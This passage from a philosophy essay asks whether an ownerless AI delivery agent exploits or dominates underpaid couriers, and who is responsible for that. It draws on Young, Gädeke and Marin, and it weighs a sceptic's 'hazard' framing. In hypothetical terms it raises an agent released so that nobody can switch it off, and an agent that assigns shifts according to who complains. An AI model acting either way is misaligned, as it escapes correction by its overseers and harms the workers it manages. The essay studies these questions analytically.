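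Smyth's reply shows that the model is consistent, but Smyth doubts that people could live by it. If we tell kind homeowners that they contribute to someone's homelessness, they will probably feel ashamed, however often we assure them that nobody blames them. Young also says that we may criticise people who fail to act, and Smyth sees no psychological or social difference between criticising and blaming. Nussbaum's verdict seems right for a council that has known about the couriers for ten years. Young could accept that verdict by treating the council's inaction as an ordinary case of liability, since she never meant to give up blame altogether.

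### Acting from one's position

Gädeke (2021) warns in *Who Should Fight Domination?* that people who fight domination can end up reproducing it. Suppose we give that job to whoever is most able to help, and a rich resident adds 4 dollars an hour to each courier's wage for as long as he feels like it. The couriers now earn 10 dollars an hour, but they have to please him as well as the agent.

Gädeke instead divides responsibility according to people's positions. Dominators, the people they dominate, and the peripheral agents who keep the structure going share political responsibility. They have to acknowledge their position and undermine it, not simply use it. Bystanders who play no part in the structure have only a limited responsibility to support the others. Gädeke distinguishes these responsibilities from moral responsibility for how someone behaves within the structure. For example,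 an official who is kind to a courier at the registry office behaves well but does nothing about the rules that give the agent its power.

In OWNED, the owner could undermine his position by giving up his right to dismiss couriers at will. OWNERLESS has no owner, and if the agent isn't a dominator either, most of the work of changing the arrangement falls to the peripheral agents and the couriers. The officials who let the business operate are especially important, because they can attach conditions to its registration.

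Marin agrees that positions matter but thinks Young misunderstands how. On Young's account, people contribute to injustice through their jobs and purchases, but they try to end it as citizens persuading other citizens. Young gives the example of American students who campaigned against sweatshops by lobbying their universities. Marin points out that the students were persuasive partly because people saw them as respectable and knowledgeable. She thinks people have a responsibility to use the powers their position gives them in ways that defy what others expect of someone in that position.

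Marin's main example is the 1970s campaign for wages for housework. By asking for a wage, women treated cooking and cleaning as work rather than an expression of love. The campaigners argued that the demand could have an effect even if nobody paid, because it revealed how much the economy relied on free labour. Marin claims only that the campaign called on women to act from the position they already occupied, not that it was the best possible campaign.

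The couriers could do something similar by sending the agent a bill for the time they spend waiting outside restaurants. But Marin also thinks the effect of such an act depends on how other people interpret it, and the agent might record the bill as an error. In MARKET the buyers are machines too, so the couriers would need a human audience, such as a newspaper or the town council. As machines run more of the economy, it may become harder to find one whose opinion makes a difference.

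### What the agent owes, and what its makers owe

A court could order the agent's company to pay the couriers and take the money from its wallet. This doesn't show that the agent has a duty to pay, since a court can also take money from a dead man's account. A moral duty seems to require a capacity for moral thought. If the delivery agent lacks this capacity, it can still follow a rule about wages, but someone else has the duty to make sure it does.

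Young's shared responsibility would be even more demanding, because people fulfil it by persuading others and organising with them. Some AI agents could do that. In MARKET, an agent could propose to its competitors that they all raise the wage to 10 dollars, which none of them could afford to do alone. An agent that did this because it understood the couriers' complaint might have a responsibility of its own. Young accepts that corporations can be responsible, so being artificial doesn't rule an agent out.

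If the agent has no duties, the lawyer has to look at the people who built it, released it or let it carry on. The dead owner in OWNERLESS is the obvious candidate, because he set the agent up and made no arrangements for it after his death. If the state inherited the agent and its money, it could repay the couriers from the wallet and change how the agent treats them, even though the state did nothing to cause the problem.

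The developer of the free AI model has less to answer for. It made the agent possible, but so did the company that made the couriers' phones. Someone who released an agent that nobody could switch off would be in a different position, because they would know in advance that no one could correct its mistakes. They could reasonably have to pay for those mistakes even if they neither intended them nor gained from them. This would be a form of strict liability, like an owner's liability for damage done by their property, except that this owner has deliberately let go of the property.

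The town council and the company that hosts the agent are harder to blame while they know nothing about the couriers. Once they know, they are tolerating something they could stop. The council could also require every delivery business to deposit money before it starts. Covering a shortfall of 4 dollars an hour over 12 forty-hour weeks would take a deposit of 1,920 dollars per courier. The couriers in WASTE could then recover something even though the account was locked.

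### Accident, hazard or disempowerment

A sceptic could say that the lawyer should never have talked about exploitation or domination. Nobody says that a faulty boiler exploits the family it poisons. If no human gains from a harm or directs it, we could likewise call it an accident, a hazard or a case of disempowerment.

There is a good practical argument for this position. Safety inspectors can order a boiler repaired without showing that it wanted or gained anything. If a court couldn't help the couriers until it had decided whether the delivery agent was conscious, the couriers might wait for years. The sceptic can also point out that exploitation and domination are accusations. People who make them usually want an apology or some sign of shame, and it may be pointless to want either from software.

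The sceptic also argues that stretching these words makes them less useful. This is why Malmqvist and Szigeti don't call everyone who profits an exploiter, and Gädeke is similarly careful about muggers who rely on luck. Applying the words to machines may blur them, and may also help the guilty, because a company whose software underpays people could claim that the software is the exploiter.

"Accident" is a poor substitute, however, because an accident interrupts the normal course of events, and low pay is normal for the couriers. Young also observed that people tend to treat structural harms they can't trace to anyone's actions as misfortunes they have to live with. "Hazard" is better, since a hazard can last for years and someone can have a duty to remove it. But we usually regulate hazards to stop people from becoming worse off, and the couriers are better off with the agent than without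 it. People talk about exploitation partly because a deal can leave someone better off and still be unfair.

The sceptic could answer that the couriers are simply underpaid. They are underpaid, but saying so doesn't distinguish an agent that can't afford to pay more from one that keeps 10 of every 16 dollars because the couriers have nowhere else to go. The couriers need to know which kind of agent they work for, because only the second could raise their pay on its own.

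Calling the agent's power a hazard could also lead the town to choose the wrong remedy. Engineers reduce a hazard by making harm less likely, so they might train the agent to dismiss fewer people unfairly. The couriers would be safer, but a republican would say that the engineers had only made the master kinder. "Disempowerment" comes closer to the couriers' complaint, although it suggests that they lost power they may never have had.

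The sceptic has a stronger case if the software doesn't respond to the couriers at all. If it picks one of five fixed rotas at random, nothing they do can affect their shifts, and "hazard" may describe their situation well enough. But if it tracks who complains and uses this to assign shifts, a courier has to consider how it will respond before she speaks to a journalist, which she never has to do with a hazard like a boiler.
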